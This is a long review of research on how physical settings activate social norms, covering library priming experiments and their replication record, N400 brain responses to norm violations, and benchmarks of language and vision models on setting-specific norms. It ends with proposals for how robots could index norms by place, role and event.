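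Aarts and Dijksterhuis considered the possibility that the goal merely activates more of what people know about a place. They replied that students who had only studied the picture showed no effect. But those students had no reason to think about going to the library, so the comparison cannot show whether the students who expected to visit thought about its rules in particular. Adding words such as "shelf" and "novel" to the word task would have been a better test. If expecting a visit also sped up responses to those words, the goal would have activated ideas about libraries in general, not just quietness.

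The picture alone may also have had an effect. Students who only studied the library picture recognised the silence words 10 ms faster than those who expected to visit the station, a difference that was not significant. But their times varied widely, and the margin of error was about 40 ms either way, so the experiment could not rule out that the picture alone had as large an effect as the one found for the expected visit.

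### The replication record

No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of any of the three experiments. The closest work is a follow-up by the same researchers and a colleague, *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003). They again showed people a library and gave them the goal of visiting it, to test whether the effect depended on people's tendency to conform.

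The original results were not far from the usual cut-off for statistical significance. In the main tests, chance alone would produce differences so large about 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the cut-off is 5 per cent. If the true effects were exactly as large as the observed ones, each experiment would have had about a 60 per cent chance of reaching significance, and all three would have succeeded only about one time in five. A careful repetition of the experiments could therefore easily have failed, though that alone does not make the original results suspicious.

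*Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008) seemed to offer support but turned out to be worthless as evidence. It reported two studies in which a picture of a library or restaurant made the setting's norms more relevant if viewers expected to go there and if the picture showed people or traces of them, such as a glass of wine. The journal, *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, later retracted it in a notice that covered five papers by the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), three investigating committees established fraud in 55 of his publications and found no sign that his co-authors knew.

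Stapel's retracted papers also include one on how Saint Nicholas's attributes induce normative behaviour and one on the power of celebrities to activate norms. Neither is usable as evidence, though both may appear in older reviews. Traces of people could still matter, but the retracted paper on that idea is no evidence for it, and Aarts and Dijksterhuis got their library results with pictures that contained no people.

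The wider field of behavioural priming has a poor replication record. Aarts and Dijksterhuis support their theory with a famous study in which students walked more slowly after being reminded of old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the study with automatic timing and a larger sample and found no effect. In a second experiment, they led half of the experimenters to expect slow walking and the other half to expect the opposite. Participants slowed down only when the experimenter expected them to.

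Another retest repeated an earlier study by Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg, who had reported that people did better on a general knowledge test after describing a typical professor than after describing a football hooligan. *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, which reports the retest, calls the effect "an elusive phenomenon". *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* raises similar problems for studies in everyday settings.

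These failures cast more doubt on some of the library results than on others. The walking and quiz studies used subtle reminders, whereas Aarts and Dijksterhuis openly told students that they would visit the library. A computer also presented the words and recorded the responses, and the people who counted how often students cleared crumbs didn't know which place each student expected to visit. That leaves less room for the kind of influence Doyen found. Faster recognition of a word after a related cue is also much better established than a change in how people walk or speak, so the word-recognition result is the most credible of the three. The changes in voice and manners are the kind of result that has most often failed to replicate, so they are best treated as unconfirmed.

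### A brain response to things that do not fit

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. A single reading is mostly noise, so researchers average readings from many trials, aligned to the moment a word or picture appears. The N400 is a dip in this average about 400 ms after the word. It is larger when the word's meaning doesn't fit what came before, as with the last word of "He watered the flowers with gravel".

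In *How culture gets embrained*, Mu, Kitayama and colleagues (2015) recorded EEG from 25 people from China and 25 from the United States as they considered behaviours that suited a situation or violated its norms. In both groups, violations produced an N400 over the central and parietal regions, towards the top and back of the head. Over the frontal and temporal regions, the effect was clearly larger in the Chinese participants. The two groups didn't differ in their response to violations of ordinary meaning, which Mu and colleagues took as a sign that culture affects the detection of norm violations in particular.

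The basic effect has held up well. *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations* (2025) analysed recordings from 197 European American and 178 Japanese students. Each student twice saw 102 pairings of a behaviour and a place, such as singing in a hospital or singing at a choir performance. Behaviours that violated a norm produced a robust N400, which peaked about 430 ms after the name of the behaviour appeared. No result in the priming studies comes from a sample this large.

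The evidence for a cultural difference is much weaker. The hypothesis of the 2025 study was that sensitivity to violations would be greater in Japan, where norms are tighter, among carriers of certain variants of a dopamine receptor gene. Japanese carriers did respond more strongly, but there were only 28 of them. The other 150 Japanese participants responded more weakly than comparable Americans, the opposite of what one would expect if a tight culture simply made people more alert to violations. A 2022 study with about 30 people per group found no cultural difference.

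In Medical Xpress' *Brain activity reveals how detecting violations of social norms varies between cultures* (2015), a news report on the research, one of Mu's co-authors suggested that both groups detected the violation but only the Chinese participants went on to infer what the violator was thinking. This goes well beyond the evidence. Voltage at the front of the scalp doesn't show which part of the brain produced it, let alone what the person was thinking. Studies have also disagreed so much about where on the head the effect appears that the 2025 team averaged over the whole scalp for its main analysis. Mu's team recommended follow-up work with fMRI scans, which locate brain activity more precisely.

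### Surprise or a norm

Psychologists commonly treat the N400 as a marker of violated expectations, but people can expect a behaviour without thinking it is required. Singing in a hospital, for example, is rare as well as against the norm. In the 90-society survey, people rated behaviours as less appropriate when they thought them rarer, so almost any set of norm violations will also be surprising.

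If the N400 measured how strongly a community insists on a norm, it should be larger for strong violations than for weak ones. The 2025 study found no significant difference between the two, so the researchers combined them. This result would be expected if the N400 reflected only whether a behaviour fits the place. It doesn't clearly support surprise as the explanation either, because strong violations should be more surprising as well as more serious.

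Researchers could separate the effect of norms from the effect of surprise by comparing behaviours that are common but prohibited with others that are rare but harmless. Checking one's phone during a film annoys people but hardly surprises them. Knitting at a bus stop is unusual, yet nobody would object. If the N400 reflects norms, it should be larger for the phone, and if it reflects surprise, it should be larger for the knitting.

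The existing recordings might also help, because participants in the 2025 study saw every pairing twice. Singing in a hospital should be less surprising the second time, but the norm against it is the same. Comparing the two presentations would show how much of the response remains after the first. The response will probably shrink somewhat anyway, because the brain responds less to repeated words, so only a response that stayed as large would be informative.

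Mu's comparison with violations of ordinary meaning partly answers the objection. If the N400 to norm violations were simply the usual response to things that don't make sense, any group difference in it should also appear for violations of ordinary meaning. Mu found no such difference, but with two groups of 25 that is weak evidence that none exists. Later studies also cast doubt on the group difference for norm violations, which the argument needs.

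Participants in the 2025 study were also asked about norms. After each behaviour, they rated how much it violated the situation, from 1 (normal) to 4 (very violating). They knew from the start that they would have to make these ratings, and they made 204 of them. The recording therefore captures the brain's response before participants answered, but while they were already preparing to answer.

Salvador, Mu and colleagues (2020) proposed in *When norm violations are spontaneously detected* that sensitivity to violations depends on a person's goals, much as Aarts and Dijksterhuis had proposed for the library. With cues too brief to notice, they tried to activate either relationship goals or neutral goals in 91 young Americans, then showed them normal and norm-violating behaviours. Unnoticed cues are among the most disputed methods in priming research, so there is some reason to doubt this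 design too.

Even if the N400 reflected only norms, it would not show when the norm became active. The picture had been on the screen for two seconds when the behaviour's name appeared. The hospital scene might have activated a norm of quiet during that time, or the word "singing" might have brought the norm to mind. To show that the norm came first, researchers would need a sign of it in the recording before the behaviour's name appears.

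### How early a setting could act

Research on vision suggests that people could know where they are well before any of these responses. In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 20 ms and asked people whether each contained an animal. Brain responses to photographs with and without animals began to differ after about 150 ms. In 2009, Michelle Greene and Aude Oliva reported that people could classify scenes correctly three times out of four after seeing them for 19 to 67 ms. The brain goes on processing an image after it disappears, so these exposure times don't measure how long people need to recognise a scene.

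Greene and Oliva also found that people needed less viewing time to judge a scene's general properties, such as whether one could walk through it, than to say whether it was a forest or a lake. This matters for the open question of whether the features of a place activate norms directly or only after a person recognises the setting. If they do so directly, some norms could come to mind slightly before the person recognises the place. Before a person knows that a place is a beach, its wide, open space might suggest that one may walk about.

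The N400 sets an upper limit on how long people need to detect that a behaviour doesn't fit a place. They have registered the misfit by about 430 ms after reading the behaviour's name, much earlier than the 1.1 seconds or so that participants took to accept a local action by pressing a key. But the response may not involve a norm at all, so the limit may not apply to recalling norms. In the restaurant experiment, a picture shown for 400 ms and followed by a 100 ms blank was enough for people to answer correctly about restaurant manners, though they could keep thinking about the restaurant while reading the word.

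Judgments under time pressure are a different kind of evidence, because the question need not mention norms. When rushed, Phillips and Cushman's participants called immoral acts impossible. Morality affected their answers before they had thought the matter through, even though it was strictly irrelevant to the question.

This is good evidence that norms influence people even when nobody asks about right and wrong, but we can learn little from it about settings. People also tended to treat irrational acts as impossible, so the effect may come from a habit of ignoring acts that nobody sensible would choose. And an act such as theft is immoral in any setting. To test whether the setting matters, researchers could ask people, under the same time pressure, whether it is possible to shout in a library or on a beach. If people answered "impossible" more often for the library, its norm would have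 influenced them without any mention of what one is supposed to do.

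## Computer models tested against people's setting-specific judgments

If people's judgments about a setting are as orderly as the experiments suggest, a program should be able to learn them. Sarathy and colleagues tried this in 2017 with answers from their yes/no experiment on permissions. More recently, researchers have asked similar questions of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and vision-language models, which also process pictures or video.

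### Norms with a belief interval

Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as a rule:

C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ D(A)

C₁ to Cₙ are conditions on the context, A is an action or state, and D is one of three operators: O for obligatory, F for forbidden and P for permitted. For example, "X is in a library ⇒ F(X yells)" means that nobody in a library may yell. A rule can have several conditions, so it can depend on more than the setting. A separate rule about talking to visitors could apply only if X is in a library and works at the enquiry desk.

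Each norm also has an interval [α, β], which comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning from incomplete evidence. α is the belief in the norm, the share of the evidence that supports it, and β is its plausibility, the share that doesn't contradict it. Sarathy and colleagues give [0.3, 0.6] as an example for the norm against talking in a library, which means that 30 per cent of the evidence supports the norm, 40 per cent contradicts it and 30 per cent is undecided. For the norm against yelling, they give [0.9, 1].

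Unlike a single probability, the interval distinguishes ignorance from disagreement. A robot that knows nothing about eating in boardrooms has the interval [0, 1]. A robot that has asked a thousand people and found them evenly split has an interval very close to [0.5, 0.5]. Both intervals are centred on 0.5, but one more opinion would be useful only to the first robot.

A norm frame is a set of norms that have the same context conditions and the same operator, such as all the permissions for a library. Frames let the program reason about only the few norms that apply to one place. The program learns each frame separately, and nothing in the learning rule makes the frames consistent. It could learn both that people may talk in a library and that they must not, if the groups who answered the two questions had different views.

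### Learning from one person at a time

The program learns from sources, each of which endorses a norm, rejects it or gives no information about it, and has a weight for its reliability. Sarathy and colleagues wanted this format to cover observations and written signs as well as answers to questions. In their example, a newcomer to a library sees somebody eating in an armchair despite a sign that bans food. The program would record the eater as endorsing the permission to eat and the sign as rejecting it, and its conclusion would depend on the weight of each. In their test, the sources were all survey participants, with equal weight.

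Every norm starts with the interval [0, 1]. The program then takes the participants in turn, works out what each one's answers imply about each norm, and mixes the result with what it believed before. If d is one participant's full set of answers, N is a norm, Bel is belief and Pl is plausibility, the implications of the answers are:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]

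Here N ∩ d is the possibility that the answers are right and the norm holds, and d \ N is the possibility that the answers are right and the norm does not hold. The formulas become very simple when a participant answers every question. If she says that reading is allowed, her answers can't be right unless reading is allowed, so d \ N is impossible and both formulas give 1. If she says it isn't allowed, both give 0. (At the very start, one of the formulas comes to zero divided by zero. The sensible reading is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.)

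The program then updates both ends of the interval in the same way:

Bel(N)new = p₁ × Bel(N)old + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

Pl(N)new = p₁ × Pl(N)old + p₂ × Pl(N | d)

The weight p₁ sets how much the program relies on what it has already learned, and p₂ sets how much it relies on the new participant. The table shows four answers about a single action, with illustrative weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Answers so far | Interval | Width | Centre |
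|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Yes | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Yes, yes | 0.36 to 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Yes, yes, no | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Yes, yes, no, yes | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

After the "no", for example, the lower end is 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.29 and the upper end is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. Every answer, yes or no, cuts the width by a fifth, so the width depends on the number of answers. The centre rises with each yes and falls with each no, so it moves towards the community agreement, the share of people who say the norm applies when asked.

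With fixed weights, later answers count for more. If the same four people had answered with the "no" first, the interval would have been 0.49 to 0.90. The program could count every answer equally by giving the nth one a weight of 1/(n + 1). After 30 answers, 13 of them "yes", the interval would then run from 13/31 to 14/31, or 0.42 to 0.45.

This narrow interval measures how much evidence the program has taken in, not how much the next 30 people might differ from these. If 13 of 30 people say yes, a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval for the share in the whole community is much wider, running from about 0.27 to 0.61. Thirty people who all agree produce a belief interval of the same width as 30 who are evenly split. With weights like these, only the centre of the interval reflects agreement, although Sarathy and colleagues describe the uncertainty that remains after learning as a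 reflection of imperfect agreement.

### The library and the jogging path

Sarathy and colleagues tested the program on 30 participants' answers about six actions in the library and six on the jogging path. Four actions were the same in both places: running, sitting, walking and washing hands. The program went through the participants' answers once in a fixed order, and its intervals narrowed around the share of people who had said yes. When it went through them many times in random order, the results were much the same.

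The program learned that running is fine on the path but not in the library. The rating studies found this kind of interaction between action and setting, which a program with one value for each action could not represent.

The test was not demanding, though. The program had a separate frame for each place, so the answers about the library could not affect what it learned about the path. Counting the yes answers for each action in each place would have given the same result. The researchers also checked the program against the answers it had learned from. They did not test whether it could predict new participants' answers or judge an action that nobody had asked about.

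The researchers also told the program which place each answer was about, so it did not have to recognise a library. The newcomer in their example has to work out that he is in one before he can learn anything specific to libraries. In a follow-up, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017) demonstrated an agent that learns norms as it encounters different contexts and also recognises which context it is in.

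### Language models that predict the average rating

The text that large language models learn from contains a great deal about how people behave and what others think of it, though nobody gives the models a list of norms for each place. Strimling and colleagues tested how much models learn about norms from this text. They asked each model to estimate the average American rating, from 0 to 9, of each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation in the 2023 survey. They repeated each question five times and averaged the estimates.

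The researchers tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025, and its estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the human averages. Those of three newer models, tested that August, explained between 82 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4) and 91 per cent (GPT-5). The researchers also calculated the mean distance between each model's estimates and the human averages, and counted how many of the 555 participants gave ratings that were further away. The last three columns show how far each model's estimate was above or below the human average for three of the combinations that GPT-4.5 got most wrong.

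| Model | Mean error | Participants with a larger error | Reading in church | Reading in class | Mumbling at the movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | −3.70 | −2.60 | −2.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | +1.62 | −0.19 | −2.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | −4.08 | −5.74 | −2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | −1.51 | −4.86 | −2.96 |

The comparison with individual people favors the models, because the models estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own. A typical participant's rating was about two points from the average, so someone who knew exactly what other Americans thought could still have scored worse than GPT-4.5 by answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a report of a shared standard, not a personal preference. They suggest that future studies also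 ask people to predict the average, so that people and models would be compared on the same task.

The models also fell well short of perfect prediction. The human averages are uncertain, with a median standard error of 0.32, so even a model that predicted the true averages exactly would miss the measured ones by roughly a quarter of a point on average. GPT-4.5's mean error was more than twice that.

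A model that knew only the average rating for each behaviour and each situation would already predict many of the ratings quite well, so a high share of explained variance does not show that a model knows the norms of each setting. The interaction, meaning the part of a rating that depends on the particular combination of behaviour and situation, is harder to predict, and Strimling and colleagues don't report separately how well the models predicted it.

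The largest errors suggest that the models had trouble here. In church, people probably pictured reading a hymn or a prayer, but three of the models gave ratings that suit someone reading a novel during the sermon. All four rated mumbling at the movies too low, perhaps because mumbling is usually bad manners, although in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. These explanations are the researchers' guesses, since nobody can tell from a rating why a model gave it. They also note that the models tended to make similar mistakes, with their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging several models would cancel only some of the errors.

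People may expect different things of robots than of each other. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, a 2024 study, GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two experiments, but all the models tested had difficulty distinguishing scenes with robots from scenes with humans. A model that has learned what a visitor may do in a library may therefore be a poor guide to what a robot may do there.

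### Norms in 90 societies

American ratings may be the easiest for models to predict, since much of the text they learn from is American. In 2026, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that each of the 90 societies in their survey gave to 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

The models made the societies look much too similar. Across the 150 combinations, the spread between societies in the models' estimates was only 43 to 49 per cent of the spread in the survey, or 47 to 54 per cent after allowing for sampling noise in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Across societies, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.23 to 0.33, while a perfect model would have scored about 0.90 because of the noise in the survey.

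Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best with behaviours that people call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviours.

Asking the models questions in the local language helped a little. The researchers could compare Algeria and Saudi Arabia especially cleanly because participants in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States, except in one case where those estimates were second closest.

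Some of the mismatch could arise because most of the survey's participants were students. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students instead of people in general. The correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, barely higher than the 0.28 for its predictions about people in general.

The models did much better at ranking the 150 combinations within a society than at ranking societies on one combination. Since norms vary far more between situations than between societies, the models have learned the larger part of the variation. A robot relying on one of them would usually distinguish the behaviour expected at a funeral from that expected at a party, but could easily miss how funerals differ between countries.

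### Choosing what to do from video

In the rating comparisons, the researchers described the setting in words, but a robot has to recognize it through its cameras. In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 short videos filmed from the point of view of the person wearing the camera. For each question, the model had to choose the most appropriate of five options for what the wearer should do next, and a justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping oneself safe.

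People chose the right action and justification 92.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25.3 per cent for always picking the same option. Without the video, Gemini scored 22.1 per cent, so its higher score depended on what the video showed.

The size of the gap depends partly on how Rezaei and colleagues built the test. They used language models to filter out questions that could be answered without the video, which excluded some of the questions models find easiest. They also required two people to agree on each answer and settled disagreements themselves, so the test includes few questions on which people differ. The scores therefore show that models do much worse than people on hard questions with an agreed answer, but they don't measure how often a model would misbehave on an ordinary day.

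Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, later had people review the agreed answers in *EgoNormia*. The reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a scene with someone mowing a lawn, for example, the agreed answer was about tidying up afterwards, not the moving mower. A model could lose marks for a sensible answer to such a question.

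Researchers also disagree about why models fail. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25 per cent to misperceiving the scene. *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark in which models classify how acceptable a pictured behaviour is in a named country, reports a larger role for perception. When the researchers supplied the correct result of the perception step, the models' accuracy rose by 9 points on one measure and 7.3 on another. This experiment is stronger evidence than the models' written reasoning, which may not be how they reached their answers. But the pictures in *NormViz* contain culturally specific content, which may be harder to recognise than the hikes and household chores in *EgoNormia*.

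Some model errors come from confusing what people in a scene are doing with what the camera wearer should do. *EgoGapBench* (2026) includes a pilot test that added an answer option to 543 *EgoNormia* questions. When the option was an action taken at random from another video, models chose it about 10 per cent of the time. When it was an action visible in the same video, they chose it 35 per cent of the time in one set of results and 52 per cent in another. Accuracy was 15 points lower in the first case and 30 points lower in the second. People in the listing studies may have made a milder form of this error if they described the picture instead of stating a norm.

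GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent when Rezaei and colleagues had it look up the five most similar scenes in their collection, with the right answers, before it answered a new question. Five randomly chosen scenes raised the score only to 41.3 per cent. The norms of similar scenes are therefore useful evidence about a new one, at least for a model. On footage of robots, the same method got five of 11 questions right and people got eight, but 11 questions are too few to show much.

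### Comparing actions in the same scene

Behaving well in a library requires knowing which of several possible actions suits it best. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing each of 8,444 images with several written actions, about 22,000 in all. Annotators in the United States and Britain rated how morally acceptable each action was in the pictured situation, from 1 to 5. Moral acceptability is narrower than appropriateness, but the design, like that of the experiments with scene pictures, holds the scene constant while the action changes.

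All the models scored 0.94 out of 1 on NDCG@5, a standard measure of ranking. But when Park and colleagues took two actions for the same image that people had rated at least a point apart, the models put them in the right order only 53 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The ranking measure can give a poor ranking a high score when most of the ratings are fairly high. Suppose an image has two actions, rated 4 and 3, and a model puts them in the wrong order. In the simplest version of the measure, the model's ranking gets 3 + 4/1.58 = 5.52, and the best possible ranking gets 4 + 3/1.58 = 5.89. The model's final score is the first number divided by the second, which is 0.94 out of a possible 1.

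The models' explanations were also misleading. They often mentioned the picture, but the verdict rarely changed when Park and colleagues removed it. A model that judges the words "accept an opened bottle of water from a stranger" without the picture can't take into account that the stranger is plainly helping someone overheated. All of the benchmark's images came from image generators, but overall rankings were equally stable in a separate check with 1,000 real photographs. That check used the forgiving kind of measure, so it doesn't show that ordering within a scene is equally poor in real photographs.

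### A good rating is not enough to act on

Most of the model comparisons test only recognition, because the model is told which behaviour to rate. In everyday life, people have to recall a suitable behaviour without being prompted. The woman in the library has to notice that the ringing phone matters, think of going outside and do so before the third ring. A robot could ask a language model to rate every action it might take, but it would first need a list of actions worth rating.

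Li and colleagues tried to test the harder ability by showing 12 models short first-person videos and asking for possible next actions, the visible facts that bear on them, and reasons linking the two. Their main score is (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3), where each part is between 0 and 1. Q_A and Q_F measure how well the model's actions and facts match those that annotators listed, and Q_S measures how well it attaches the right facts and reasons to each action. A weak part lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, a model with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.62, while the average is 0.70.

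The models often suggested a plausible action and noticed relevant facts. They were worse at finding the full range of reasonable actions and giving the right reasons for each. Asking for facts, reasons and actions in an explicit order made their chosen actions better grounded. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached only about 70 per cent of the score GPT-5.4 achieved with the annotators' full instructions.

GPT-5.4's own score against the human annotations was only 0.55, which is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Much of the shortfall may be harmless variation, since reviewers passed 95 per cent of its annotations after some cleaning up. People's answers vary too. When pairs of annotators worked on the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions would be reasonable but 0.61 on which one they would choose, as one would expect if most situations permit several actions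 and require few.

As in the rating studies, a high rating doesn't show whether an action is required or merely acceptable. A robot that always chose the most highly rated action on a fixed list could keep standing quietly beside a bookshelf after a reader had collapsed nearby. To know it should call for help, it needs to recognize that the context has changed and that a much stronger norm now applies.

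None of these studies asked a model to list what one is supposed to do in a setting, as people did in the listing experiments. Researchers could show a model the same photographs, give it the same roles and count how many of a community's ten most popular norms it names, and how early. The lists of permissions that Sarathy and colleagues published for the library and the jogging path would be enough for a small trial. If a model named "reading" and "studying" early but also listed norms that no participant had mentioned, people would then have to judge whether those extra norms apply there.

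## How a robot should look up the norms that apply

A robot that has learned thousands of norms still has to find the few that apply where it is. The simplest index for looking them up is the name of the place, so that entering a library retrieves "be quiet" and entering a restaurant retrieves "wait to be seated". People evidently use something better, since they know how to behave at a birthday party in an office. The human studies give some guidance on what a better index would contain, although a robot can behave well without working the way people do.

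### Whole contexts or single features

*Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* explored two models of how a context activates its norms and what each would mean for a robot's design.

In a whole-context model, the agent works out what kind of place it is in, then loads all the norms stored for that kind of place. Malle and colleagues think the agent would identify the place by adding up evidence rather than working through a checklist, so a library without an issue desk would still count as a library. In a feature model, single features, such as a chair or somebody giving a speech, activate norms directly.

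The models are easiest to compare in a place whose features do not usually occur together. Suppose a couple hold their wedding dinner in the reading room of a public library, and a robot is serving the food. The room has bookshelves and a checkout desk, but also white tablecloths, flowers and a hundred guests in their best clothes.

Under the whole-context model, the robot has to decide what kind of occasion this is. If it gives more weight to the shelves and the issue desk, it loads the norms of a library, whispers when it offers the soup, and asks the guests to eat outside. If it gives more weight to the flowers and tablecloths, it loads the norms of a wedding and behaves much better, but those norms don't include keeping red wine away from the books. It could load both sets, but would then have to reconcile keeping quiet with making itself heard. A stored set of norms for weddings in libraries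 would work well, but it would be useless the following week, when the library holds a children's concert.

Under the feature model, a robot serving a wedding meal among bookshelves keeps the wine away from the books even though nobody foresaw the event, because the books themselves activate that norm. When a guest stands up and taps a glass, the robot stops serving. However, the shelves also activate the norm of keeping quiet, so the robot still whispers when it tells guests about the soup. At the end of the meal, the empty plates activate the norm of bringing the bill. That would be a serious mistake, and the robot avoids it only if it knows the event is a wedding.

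The same feature can also mean different things in different places. A phone on a café table belongs to a stranger, while a phone on a shop's display stand is there for people to pick up. The robot has to know something about the place to tell them apart, and the feature model was supposed to work without that knowledge.

In 2019, Malle and colleagues suggested that a robot could use norms to narrow down the context, and the context to narrow down the norms. A few striking objects activate some norms, and because norms are so specific to contexts, even a few of them make one context much more likely. The robot then looks for other features of that context and predicts further norms, which it can test by watching people. At the wedding, the shelves would suggest a library, so the robot would expect quiet. A hundred people laughing would be evidence against that prediction, and therefore against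 this being a library on an ordinary day.

### Why the experiments cannot decide

Malle's group used only typical scenes. A photograph of an ordinary library shows both the setting and its usual features, so either model would explain why people list "be quiet" and why they accept local actions faster. To tell the models apart, researchers would need scenes whose features don't match the setting.

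Researchers could use the pub lined with old books, mentioned at the start, to test whether objects activate norms directly or only the setting does. They could show one group the pub with its books and another the same pub with a wall of old clocks, which would be about as unusual in a pub but carry no rule about noise. Participants would name the place, so that the researchers could exclude anyone who mistook it, and then judge whether talking loudly is allowed there. If the books activate the norm of quiet directly, people should take longer to accept loud talk in the pub with books. If only the setting matters, they should take equally long in both.

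A delay would still not prove the feature model, because under the whole-context model the books might make people briefly consider that the place is a library. A better test would use a feature that reveals nothing about the setting, such as a person giving a speech. Researchers could add the same speaker to pictures of a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom, and time people as they judge whether they are supposed to listen. If the speaker activates the norm, people should answer about as quickly for the beach as for the boardroom.

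Even then, someone could reply that a speech on a beach is a context of its own, with its own norms. If every added feature creates a new context, the two models predict the same behaviour and differ only in how they store the norms. The choice would still matter to an engineer, because storing and searching norms takes memory and time.

### What belongs in the index

The scene experiments suggest that a robot should look up norms by role as well as by place. Malle and colleagues assigned participants a role before each picture, so the norms they collected for a restaurant are those of one role there. A robot will often have a different role. In a library, for example, a robot that reshelves books is supposed to take them from the tables where visitors left them, which would be odd for a visitor to do.

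A robot also needs to distinguish people's roles to learn norms correctly. Malle and colleagues point out that a program that watched a classroom without doing so would infer that the teacher was violating norms. Wen (2021), in *Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition*, argues that roboticists have given too little attention to role-based ethical theories, and proposes a model that combines roles with norms.

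The task also affects which norm applies, and so what a request means, even when the place, the objects and the words are the same. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) describes someone in a shared kitchen who asks an assistant to pass a mug, when one mug is clean and two contain old coffee. If the person wants a drink, the request is for the clean mug. If people are cleaning up after an event, it is probably for a dirty one.

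Abrams and colleagues tested such cases with 210 people, who read short descriptions and chose the object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 of 120 scenes in which the object favoured by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. In these scenes, half of the answers named only that object, and another third named it along with others. People therefore use norms in this way, but less uniformly than the mug example suggests. Agreement was presumably lower in the 69 discarded scenes.

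Events also belong in the index. Sarathy and colleagues list three norms that could explain why the woman in the library whispers "hold on" and leaves. The first is to answer when somebody calls, the second is not to talk on the phone in a library, and the third is that brief whispering there is allowed. The ringing activates the first norm wherever she is, so an index of places would not list it under "library".

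Malle's group started with 40 kinds of place. If each had five kinds of occasion, six roles and two times of day, a robot that stored a separate list of norms for every combination of these conditions would need 2,400 lists. At six norms per list, roughly the number people typed per picture, the robot would store 14,400 entries, most of them repeats. It could store fewer by attaching to each norm only the conditions that norm needs, as Sarathy and colleagues' format allows. "Answer when somebody calls" would then need one condition, and "do not talk on the phone" would need two, the place and the call.

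### General norms with local exceptions

People accepted about half of the prescriptions that earlier participants had named for other scenes. A robot that treated a setting's list as complete would miss all the ones they accepted. The proportion is probably lower for actions in general, because the researchers left out actions that would be absurd in the scene, but it is clearly not zero.

This is a reason to store some norms as general defaults, which apply everywhere unless a more local rule overrides them. The table gives invented entries for a robot waiter at library events.

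| Norm | Holds when | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Clear away what you have used | Always | Somebody is still using it |
| Call for help loudly | Somebody has collapsed | None |
| Keep your voice down | In a library | Private event, or emergency |
| Keep drinks away from the books | In a library | None |
| Bring the bill after the meal | Serving diners | The hosts are paying |

At the wedding, the robot would speak up, keep the wine away from the shelves and disregard the bill, although nobody had written a list for weddings in libraries. The format saves more space for prohibitions than for prescriptions. Only about half of the popular prohibitions were specific to one scene, compared with nearly nine in ten prescriptions, so more prohibitions could go into a general list. An intermediate level could hold norms shared by similar settings, such as all the places where people expect quiet.

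When a default conflicts with an exception, the more specific rule usually takes precedence. "Staff at the enquiry desk may talk" takes precedence over "keep quiet in the library" because it applies to only some of the cases that the library rule covers. *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson's (2025) doctoral thesis, sorts conflicts by how the norms' conditions overlap. In a direct conflict, the two norms cover the same cases. In an indirect conflict, one norm covers all of the other's cases and more, so the other is more specific. In an intersecting conflict, the norms share some cases, but each also covers cases that the other does not.

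The dinner in the library is an intersecting conflict. "You should not eat in the library", one of Olson's example sentences, also applies in libraries without weddings, and "Wedding guests eat the dinner" also applies at weddings outside libraries. Neither norm is more specific than the other, so specificity cannot determine which one to follow.

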